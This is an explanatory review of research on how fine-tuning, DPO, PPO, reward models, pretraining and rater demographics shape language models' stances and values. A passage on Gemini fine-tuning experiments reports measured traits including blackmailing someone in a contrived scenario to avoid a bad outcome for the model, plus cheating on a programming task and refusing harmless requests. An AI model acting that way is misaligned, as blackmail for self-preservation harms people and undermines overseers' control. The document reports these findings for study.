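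The researchers' table shows that Llama's opposition to immigration increased by 0.46 in the oppose condition. Their text seems to misprint this as the change in support, which would mean that training on anti-immigration labels made the model more favourable to immigration.

### Why the starting stance matters under DPO

The researchers explain the amplification by saying that DPO's gradient is strongest when the preferred answer is already likely. Their equation doesn't show this. DPO's loss for one pair is

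−ln σ(β × Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. At the start of training, Δ is zero for every pair, so each pair gets the same weight in the gradient regardless of how likely its answers are.

The solution derived earlier, in which training adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds, offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a fine-tuned model's answers are 30 percent supportive, 68 percent neutral and 2 percent opposing, and that training multiplies the preferred stance's probability by e², or about 7.4, divides the rejected stance's by the same number, and then rescales all three to sum to one. If the labels favour support, supportive answers rise from 30 to 76 percent. If they favour opposition, opposing answers rise from 2 to only 17 percent. The push is equally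 strong, but the rarer stance gains less probability. A stronger push would make even a rare stance dominant, as happened with Llama on abortion.

Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to its reference model, but their equation implies the opposite. To bring σ to 0.88, β × Δ has to reach 2, which takes a Δ of 20 when β is 0.1 but only 4 when β is 0.5. The statement would be correct under the inverse definition of β that Christian and colleagues use, but Bhatia and colleagues use the usual one. They cite an experiment with several values of β as confirmation. A run that stops early could show this pattern, because the gradient at the start of training is proportional to β, but a run that reached the optimum could not.

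### Why PPO barely moved some models

PPO hardly changed the WildChat models. In the smaller Llama, support for immigration stayed the same in the support condition and fell by 0.02 in the oppose condition. The researchers attribute these small changes to the KL penalty. In a separate test, weakening the penalty allowed somewhat larger shifts.

The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had much larger effects on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. In the oppose condition, it lowered their support for immigration by 0.35 and raised their opposition by 0.37. PPO increased opposition more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. These figures may be wrong, because the revised paper prints identical magnitudes for the smaller Llama and the smaller Qwen, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

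The difference probably arises because PPO can reward only what the policy already writes. For example, the WildChat models rarely take a side on abortion. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca do so more often, so PPO can make the favoured answers more common. DPO doesn't depend on this, because the stored pairs contain both stances whatever the policy would write. The same preference labels can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning.

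### How much the value gap explains

If the value gap were the main factor, the synthetic data should always shift stances more than UltraFeedback. The table compares how much each dataset changes support in the smaller Llama, starting from its WildChat version. The synthetic figures come from the support condition.

| Algorithm | Preference data | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
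| PPO | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO | Synthetic | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Synthetic | +0.84 | +0.53 | +0.44 |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | Synthetic | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.24 |

Only DPO clearly fits the prediction. Despite its small value gap, UltraFeedback raised support more than the synthetic data did on all three topics under PPO and on two of the three under SimPO. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so with the same batch size and number of passes through the data, the models trained on it for proportionally more steps. The longer training could explain why a weak signal had as much effect as a strong one. Training on equal numbers of pairs from each dataset would remove this confound.

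The comparison between algorithms has a similar problem. The researchers followed published recommendations for each algorithm, which gave DPO a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for the other two. SimPO usually moved stances less than DPO on the synthetic data, even though it has no KL penalty. The researchers suspected that SimPO's margin was the reason, but changing the margin made little difference. The learning rate is at least as plausible a cause. The experiment therefore shows how these algorithms behave with common settings, but not how much of the difference comes from their objectives.

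### Honesty and kindness during preference training

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) follows a different kind of value through training, namely how a model weighs honesty against kindness. Models read short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The scene gives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars. The model then picks what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing".

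The researchers interpreted these choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech in humans. It gives each phrase a value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

Information is the log-probability that a listener would infer the real star rating from the phrase. Kindness is the average rating the listener would infer, so flattering phrases score higher. Impression is the log-probability that the listener would infer the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to convey. This balance, φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The researchers estimated which φ and which weights on the three terms best explained each model's choices.

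One study trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same dataset. The models' values shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. Models trained on UltraFeedback put more weight on information, while those trained on HH-RLHF put more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every dataset and training method, and training on the same data did not make the two models converge.

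Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm. But they started from versions of Qwen and Llama that the developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the difference between the two may come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. All the PPO runs also used ArmoRM, a reward model trained on parts of both feedback datasets. Switching datasets in these runs therefore changed the example answers but not the model that scored the policy's answers, so the results may understate how much the choice of feedback matters.

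The starting model doesn't outweigh the feedback on every measure. Under PPO, φ ended near 0.7 for both models and both datasets, and a shared reward model may have pulled the runs towards the same balance. Under DPO, φ was close to 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. In the original study, people told to be informative had a φ of 0.49.

### Gemini after fine-tuning alone

These experiments used short training runs and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar comparison from 2026 using large commercial models. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual example answers, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

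The tests covered safety rather than political stances. They measured how often a model made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or cheated on a programming task. The researchers also looked for unwanted behaviour in replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The fine-tuned and released models behaved very similarly across the tests. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

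The finding is consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that much of a finished model's behaviour can already be in place after supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that later stages can't change that behaviour. If Gemini's later training rarely rewarded one answer to an ethical dilemma over another, it would have left the model's choices unchanged, much as preference pairs with no value gap would. The team also credits the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning, because both versions of each model started from the same pretrained model.

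A more direct test puts a chosen trait into the example answers. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits Gemini was supposed to have, then on synthetic chats in which it displayed them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training examples.

### Who wrote the example answers

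Finding that a stance appears during fine-tuning doesn't show where it came from. In Value Drifts, Llama became neutral by imitating replies from GPT-3.5 and more supportive of immigration by imitating text-davinci-003. OpenAI had already trained both of the imitated models on human feedback. Llama's neutrality could therefore come from OpenAI's raters, the instructions OpenAI gave them or some other part of GPT-3.5's training. Someone analyzing only Llama's training would still attribute it to supervised fine-tuning.

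Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* describes an experiment that changed the author of the answers and kept the prompts fixed. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and collected four sets of answers. One was the original set, written by DeepSeek R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ 32B. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set and tested it for three traits that Gemini had shown after its usual fine-tuning:

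- Date confusion: doubting that the year is 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- Blackmail: threatening someone in a contrived scenario to avoid a bad outcome for the model.
- Negative emotion: expressing distress after a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

Different traits can have different sources, even within one fine-tuning stage. Date confusion and blackmail depended largely on which model wrote the training answers. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, but not when the model learned from the original Olmo answers. When Kimi or GLM wrote the answers, the trained model's scores also tended to be close to the writer's. Negative emotion hardly varied with the writer, but it fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's. Olmo's base model also expressed less of it than Gemini's after training on the same data, so pretraining seems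 to matter for this trait as well.

The team also tried to find the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and the reverse arrangement removed it. But when the researchers trained on Gemini's answers and deleted those 734 examples, the confusion remained. The same happened with blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. Gemini's remaining answers were evidently enough to produce each trait without the deleted examples.

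If a developer deletes every political example from the fine-tuning data and the model's politics stay the same, the remaining answers could still be responsible, because they have the same author as the deleted ones. Replacing the author is a better test. A researcher could keep the users' prompts from WildChat, have a model that readily takes sides write new replies, and fine-tune Llama again. If Llama then took sides too, GPT-3.5's replies would be the source of its neutrality. To find out why GPT-3.5 wrote neutral replies, the researcher would need to run similar experiments on GPT-3.5's own training, which OpenAI hasn't made possible for outsiders.

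## The same preference data on different base models

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained and fine-tuned language model and replacing only its last layer. If what the other layers have learned affects the scores, two reward models built on different base models could reward different values even when trained on identical preference data.

Christian and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper with reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

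### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* took the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how ten public reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. The search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, but it also scores code fragments and parts of words that no assistant would give.

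One developer used the same preference data to train two of the ten models. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love", while the Llama-based one put "freedom" and "Freedom" first, with "LOVE" just behind. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect the preference data caused this, because such words may appear more often in rejected answers.

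Raw scores can't be compared between reward models (one model's averaged about −30 and another's about +17), so the researchers compared how the models ranked the tokens. The 2026 paper attributes over a quarter of the variation in these rankings to the choice of base model. That figure seems to come from considering the base model alone. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also accounted for developer, size and position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. In that analysis, leaderboard position explained most of the variation, with a coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.05 for the base model. But base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate, because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked above all six Llama-based ones on the leaderboard.

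### Words for agency and words for communion

To measure values rather than single words, Christian and colleagues used two dictionaries from psychology. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

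The researchers tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and the wording varied slightly, such as "of all time" instead of "ever". For each model and question, they ranked the dictionary words by score and took the median rank of each category.

On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal is good evidence that the scores reflect some kind of approval, because if a model simply gave familiar words higher scores, the same words would rank high on both kinds of question.

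The moral foundations results mostly fail this check. Gemma-based models did rank care words higher as answers about the best thing and lower as answers about the worst. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group of models that ranked the words higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst. The 2025 study had already found that most of the ten models scored common English words higher, even when asked about the worst thing.

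The agency and communion differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks are normally distributed, a randomly chosen result from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

The preference for agency in Llama-based models is also only relative to Gemma-based models. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

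The survey can't show that the base model caused the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The developers also used different training methods and, in some cases, different preference data.

### Looking for the difference in the language models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues recorded the probability that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) assigned to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as the next token after each question. On questions about the best thing, Llama ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma did and communion nouns lower. Both differences again reversed on questions about the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed the same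 pattern.

These results are statistically very clear. Because the tests treat the 54 questions as the observations, they show that the difference between these two models holds across wordings, but not how often two language models from different developers would differ this much.

### A reward computed from two language models

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models by calculating the reward that would turn one into the other. If Gemma is the reference model and Llama the new policy, rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives

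r(y) = β ln(P_Llama(y) / P_Gemma(y)) + β ln Z.

This is called an implicit reward because nobody trained a model to produce it. The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so neither it nor the factor β affects how the answers rank. The remaining log-ratio is positive for answers Llama gives more often than Gemma does, and negative for answers Gemma gives more often.

The paper's inverse definition of β implies dividing the log-ratio by β, but the paper multiplies by it, as in the standard version given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). This inconsistency doesn't affect the results, because the researchers leave β out of the score they use.

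The log-ratio alone is a poor guide to how the models differ, because it can be huge for answers that neither model would give. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the answer's average probability under the two models:

score(y) = ½ (P_Gemma(y) + P_Llama(y)) × ln(P_Llama(y) / P_Gemma(y)).

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.10 and Llama gives it 0.40. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. The average probability is 0.25, so the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or 0.35. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

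| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Average probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The code fragment is the biggest difference between the models by log-ratio, but its score is practically zero after weighting. However, the weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, so the scores are better understood as a list of the most noticeable differences between the models' answers.

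To check that the score detects real changes in values, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tested which of eight candidate scores ranked those ten words highest when comparing the copy with the original. The mixture-weighted score did best according to the main text, but according to the appendix, a score weighted only by the new model's probability did equally well. They chose the mixture because swapping the two models then reverses the list.

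For the original question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50), so it was the answer that most distinguished Llama. "Love" scored −0.39, but the asterisks that begin bold text scored even lower (−0.51), so the biggest difference on Gemma's side was in formatting. The rest of the list doesn't divide neatly into agency and communion either. Llama also gave "Friend" and "Har" more often, presumably the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", which are communion words.

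The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs. The pairs are not independent tests, because the same few models appear in many of them and all belong to two families. But they show that the difference isn't limited to the two small models.

The gap also grew with the size of the Gemma model. When each Gemma was compared with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" scored 0.50 for the smallest Gemma, 0.83 for the middle one and 1.29 for the largest. Llama's probability for "Freedom" was the same each time, so the larger Gemma models must have given it less probability. This could mean that they prefer "Love" more strongly, or only that larger models put more of their probability on whichever answer they rank first.

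### Training reward models on identical data

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to find out whether the starting model causes the difference. They started from the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 3-billion-parameter Llama, and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. They used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Each run went through its data twice.

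For a pair in which answer A is preferred to answer B, training minimises

−ln σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. This makes the model score A above B, but it puts no direct constraint on answers outside the data. Few preference datasets are likely to contain a comparison of "Love" with "Freedom". The reward model has to generalise from other pairs, and the way it does so can depend on the layers it inherited.

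The researchers repeated the exhaustive token search every 1,000 training steps. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first check, narrowed until about the fourth, and then stayed roughly constant without closing. Each step used 16 preference pairs, so the gap stopped narrowing before the models had seen all the data once, and the second pass changed it little.

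The preference data made the models more similar. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered its ranking of communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy". Murthy and colleagues similarly found that differences narrowed but did not disappear when they trained policies on honesty and kindness.

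More data reduced the remaining gap, while the choice of dataset mattered little. Christian and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 preference pairs were needed to remove most of the difference between Gemma and Llama. This estimate is rough because the larger samples also meant more training steps, and because they report only one run per combination, so they couldn't measure how much the gap varies by chance.

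The result also doesn't extend to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Training on Skywork did not narrow its distance from the other two, even after 106,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues add two public reward models that another team had built on Gemma and Llama with over 630,000 pairs, and these still differed strikingly. But that team's method keeps the language model's original output layer and penalises the reward model for losing the ability to generate text. Because the method deliberately preserves part of the starting model, it could also preserve its values, so the gap doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few to erase the difference in ordinary training. The same team made the two models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first in the 2025 study, so the best-known illustration of inheritance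 may overstate what happens with the usual method.

In the controlled runs, the top-scoring tokens were less clear-cut. After training on Skywork, the top five for the Llama-based model included "groot", "LOVE" and "LIFE", and those for the Gemma-based model were variants of "Wonder" and "sonder" (a recent coinage for realising that strangers have lives as complex as one's own), along with "Possibility". The evidence for inheritance in these runs comes from the median ranks of whole word lists, not from the top tokens.

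### Why identical data can leave room for inheritance

Reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still disagree about new answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, an older language model. They pretrained it five times at each of three sizes, using the same corpus but different random seeds, and built five reward models from each pretrained copy. The 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters were all about 69 percent accurate on held-out comparisons of helpfulness. But when two of them from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often.

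These experiments were about the quality of answers and summaries, not values. They show that even a new random seed in pretraining can change how a reward model generalises. Different seeds alone are unlikely to explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, because that difference had the same direction across several sizes and versions of both.

Inherited values may also persist because few preference pairs bear on them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models came to prefer harmful advice far more often than language models did after both were trained on the same 1,000 pairs, each with one sound and one harmful piece of advice. A small dataset can thus change a reward model's preferences considerably when every pair concerns the trait in question. With general preference data, it may take 100,000 pairs to shift preferences on agency and communion because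 only a few of those pairs differ on that dimension. Christian and colleagues could test this by labelling the pairs for agency and communion, or by adding a few thousand pairs that compare the two directly.

### What "pretraining" covers here

The title of the 2026 paper attributes the bias to pretraining, but all the reward models in its controlled experiment started from instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning can also affect a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained reward models from two tuned versions of the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, one from Meta and one from the Tulu 3 project. The reward models performed differently, and abilities gained in post-training seemed to carry over.

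The pretrained Gemma and Llama already differed in how they ranked agency and communion nouns, so the difference plausibly originates in pretraining. To test this directly, a researcher would build reward models from the pretrained versions, or from one pretrained model tuned in two ways. Even then, an effect attributed to "pretraining" could come from differences in text, architecture or vocabulary, so the result would not show that particular documents caused Llama's preference for "Freedom".

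### Whether the difference extends to opinions

Results from one-word answers to abstract questions may not carry over to longer text, such as an argument about immigration. Christian and colleagues respond that the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers. In that study, they used an algorithm to search for high-scoring sequences of tokens, because trying all of them would take too long. The best two-token answer about the greatest thing ever was "LOVE" in bold. But the search seems to have used only one reward model, built on Gemma, so it doesn't show that Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in longer answers.

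*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested reward models on opinions instead. Seven models scored every option in 493 OpinionQA questions, and the paper converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. When the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On average, the models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

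So reward models can differ clearly on agency and communion but share other tendencies, and comparing Llama with Gemma can't reveal the shared ones. In the 2025 study, reward models' rankings of several thousand concepts correlated more strongly with each other (0.55) than with rankings from website visitors who had compared the same concepts (0.29). The models' similarity could come from similar pretraining text or similar preference data.

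Part of Elle's result may also come from the scale of the scores, because she converted them into probabilities without first putting the models on a common scale. A reward model whose scores are close together then gets nearly even probabilities across the options, while one whose scores are far apart gets most of the probability on its top option, even if both rank the options identically.

The origin of political lean in reward models is less certain. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that public reward models lean left, and that larger ones lean further left. Training reward models on datasets of true and false statements also tended to produce a left lean. Christian and colleagues offer pretraining as an explanation for bias in reward models, but they didn't measure political stances. The lean could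 come from the starting models, the preference data or both. To find out, a researcher could repeat the controlled experiment with political statements in place of the word lists.

### From the reward model to the assistant

Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of their reward models, so they didn't show that the inherited values reach a finished assistant. Their main measure also only ranks words, whereas a policy's response depends on the size of the reward gap. Elle overlooks this when she writes that reward models with the same rankings will produce the same trained model. If two reward models rank all answers alike but one has gaps twice as large, the formula for the best policy gives that model twice the effect on the log-odds.

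In the 2025 study, the Llama-based reward model that put "freedom" first scored "Freedom" at 3.27 and "Love" at 2.67, a gap of 0.6. By a rough calculation, the exact optimum with a β of 0.1 would raise the log-odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by 6. The Gemma-based model from the same developer scored "Love" at 4.28, and "Freedom" was not among its listed top answers, all of which scored at least 3.86. Optimizing against that model would therefore lower the same log-odds by at least 4. Two policies that started out identical and were each optimized against one of these reward models would end up with log-odds at least 10 apart.

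Real training would produce a smaller difference, because developers often rescale rewards and always stop before the exact optimum, and because PPO can only reward answers that the policy writes. But the calculation shows that a modest difference between reward models could matter, so the missing experiment is worth doing.

Eisenstein and colleagues did train policies, but to write better summaries and more helpful replies. Each policy became closely fitted to the reward model that scored it. As training went on, different reward models' scores for the policy's answers grew further apart, and the gap was larger between reward models from different pretraining runs. Differences in reward models' pretraining can therefore affect the policies trained on their scores, at least for judgements of quality.

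The obvious test for values would be to train one policy twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one, but this is awkward in practice because the two families tokenize text differently. *RewardBench 2* ran PPO with 17 reward models and avoided such combinations because they are complicated to implement. It also found that training worked much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even when the reward model did well on the benchmark. A change in values under mismatched families might therefore be partly a side effect of poor training. The test would need all four combinations of policy and reward model from the two families.

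This also gives developers a reason to build the policy and the reward model from the same language model, whose stances can then reach the finished assistant through both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting the policy from Gemma instead of Llama lowers its log-odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by 1.5, and that making the same change in the reward model lowers the policy's log-odds by another 1. A developer who changes both will see a fall of 2.5. Someone who assumes that a reward model contains only the raters' preferences might attribute the fall of 1 to the raters, although they gave the same labels in both cases. A judge that scores answers by following written instructions doesn't use this kind of reward model, but it also starts from a pretrained language model.

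## Changing whose opinions the human feedback contains

To measure the raters' influence directly, a researcher would need labels from two groups of people for the same pairs of answers. Few preference datasets provide them, because most record little or nothing about who gave each label.

### A dataset that records the raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The profile covers age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country, and includes the person's own short description of their values.

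The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

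The groups ranked the models differently. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these shifts may be chance, because the rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants. The shifts also don't show a difference in values, since people can prefer a model for the length or tone of its answers. Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on any group's ratings, so they couldn't test whether the differences would carry over to a finished assistant.

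### What else differs between two groups of raters

Recruitment limits how different the groups can be. All PRISM participants spoke English and did paid work on Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. A Mexican who does paid online work in English may have more in common with an American on the same platform than with most Mexicans. Models trained on the Mexican and American participants' ratings could therefore turn out alike even if the two countries' populations disagree.

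The instructions given to raters also affect whose opinions the feedback contains, because detailed instructions make different groups label more alike. OpenAI's researchers told their contractors what to look for in an answer, whereas Kirk and colleagues left participants to decide what made an answer good.

The groups may also rate different material. PRISM participants chose their own topics, and those from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. After the first exchange, each conversation continued only with the model the participant had rated highest. A researcher who trained one model on American ratings and another on Asian ratings would therefore change the prompts and answers along with the raters. Restricting the data to shared prompts would help but would leave few ratings. One cluster of nearly identical questions about whether God exists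 included seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

Finally, ratings that disagree have to be combined. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each chose the model with the highest average rating, then checked how other participants had rated that model. The models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans tended to get higher ratings from the US sample as a whole, but lower ratings from non-white participants, than the models chosen by representative panels of 100. The average rating can improve while a minority's ratings get worse. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it was among the four opening answers.

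### Training on raters from four countries

Two researchers at Stanford University have used PRISM to test whether raters' nationality can influence a model through conversations on neutral subjects. They took about 600 pairs of answers per country from participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which participants could discuss anything they liked. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one the participant scored highest, and the rejected answer was the one they scored lowest. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) for each country, and compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries. There were 2,556 questions in total, but each country had data for only some of them.

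No copy was reliably closer to the opinions of its own raters' country than to those of the other three countries. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, all the similarity scores were between 0.70 and 0.75. Compared with its average score on the other three countries, the US copy scored 0.022 higher on its own country and the UK copy 0.021 higher, while the Chilean copy scored 0.033 lower and the Mexican copy 0.016 lower. The confidence intervals for all four differences included zero.

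Even these small differences probably don't come from the raters. Every copy scored about 0.74 on American and British opinion and lower on Chilean and Mexican opinion, so the US and UK copies would have an advantage on their own countries even if the labels had no effect.

The copies' writing styles were also similar. In 290 answers to neutral prompts, only 3 of 22 features, such as the number of colons, differed reliably between the US and UK copies. A classifier that used all 22 features identified the right copy 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

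This result is weak evidence that raters' nationality has no influence. The model was very small, each copy had few training pairs, and even ordinary preference data on wider topics rarely contains pairs that differ much in stance. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because each country's participants had written their own prompts. A better experiment would ask people in all four countries to label the same pairs of answers about contested subjects such as immigration.

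### Survey majorities in place of raters

Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training data much more closely, but their experiment had no raters. They used each group's most common answer in the OpinionQA surveys to represent its members' opinions. If 55 percent of Democrats chose one option, that option counted as the Democratic answer, and the other 45 percent had no influence on the training data.

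Besides the 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, the researchers used 156 that divide college graduates from people with at most a high school education, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They wrote 25 reworded versions of half the questions for training (the covered questions) and kept the other half out of training (the uncovered questions).

For each pair of groups, the researchers made 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The sets had the same questions and differed only in the answers that training favoured. The researchers used these sets to train the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main experiments, the last stage used the mixture under test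 and every earlier stage used an even mixture.

As before, the agreement score is the first group's share of the answers that match either group. The amplification score shows how much more one-sided the model is than its training data. If p is the first group's share of the data, then

amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

For example, Llama had a Democratic agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on a mixture that was 60 percent Democratic. Its amplification score was therefore 0.72 − 0.60, or 0.12. With a mixture that was 40 percent Democratic, its agreement score was 0.26, so its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26, or 0.14.

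The table shows the amplification scores on the covered party questions, in percentage points. Each score is an average over the eight uneven mixtures from 10 to 90 percent, and the largest possible average is 25.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
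| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

Across the three pairs of groups, amplification on covered questions was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of group pair, model and training method. On uncovered questions, the models also moved towards the more common opinion, but not as far. Agreement scores there rose mainly as the mixture went from 30 to 70 percent and levelled off outside that range, so most amplification scores were negative.

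Adding five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT data did not remove the amplification, but when the researchers trained the models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, the agreement scores stayed close to the mixture.

### Why a model can look more one-sided than its data

Some of the amplification comes from counting only a model's most likely answer. Suppose SFT teaches a model to give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 and the Republican answer 0.4 on every question, matching the training data. The Democratic answer is then always the most likely one, so the agreement score is 1 and the amplification score is 0.4, even though the model's probabilities are no more one-sided than the data.

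Liu and colleagues therefore also used the full distribution of answers to score whether a model is closer to one group's survey responses or the other's. Amplification was lower on this score for all five training methods, especially SFT, but it didn't disappear.

This second score can also exaggerate. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans answer "Yes" to a question. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 gets the highest possible Democratic score of 1, because 0.6 is further from the Republicans' 45 percent than the Democrats' 55 percent is. The researchers note that the two parties' distributions are similar on many of the questions. So for SFT, neither score shows that the model's probabilities are more one-sided than its training data.

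There is good reason to expect real amplification from DPO, because it can turn a slight preference in the labels into a large shift in log-odds. With the researchers' β of 0.1, labels that favour the Democratic answer 60 percent of the time would, at the exact optimum, move an evenly split model to a 98 percent probability of giving that answer.

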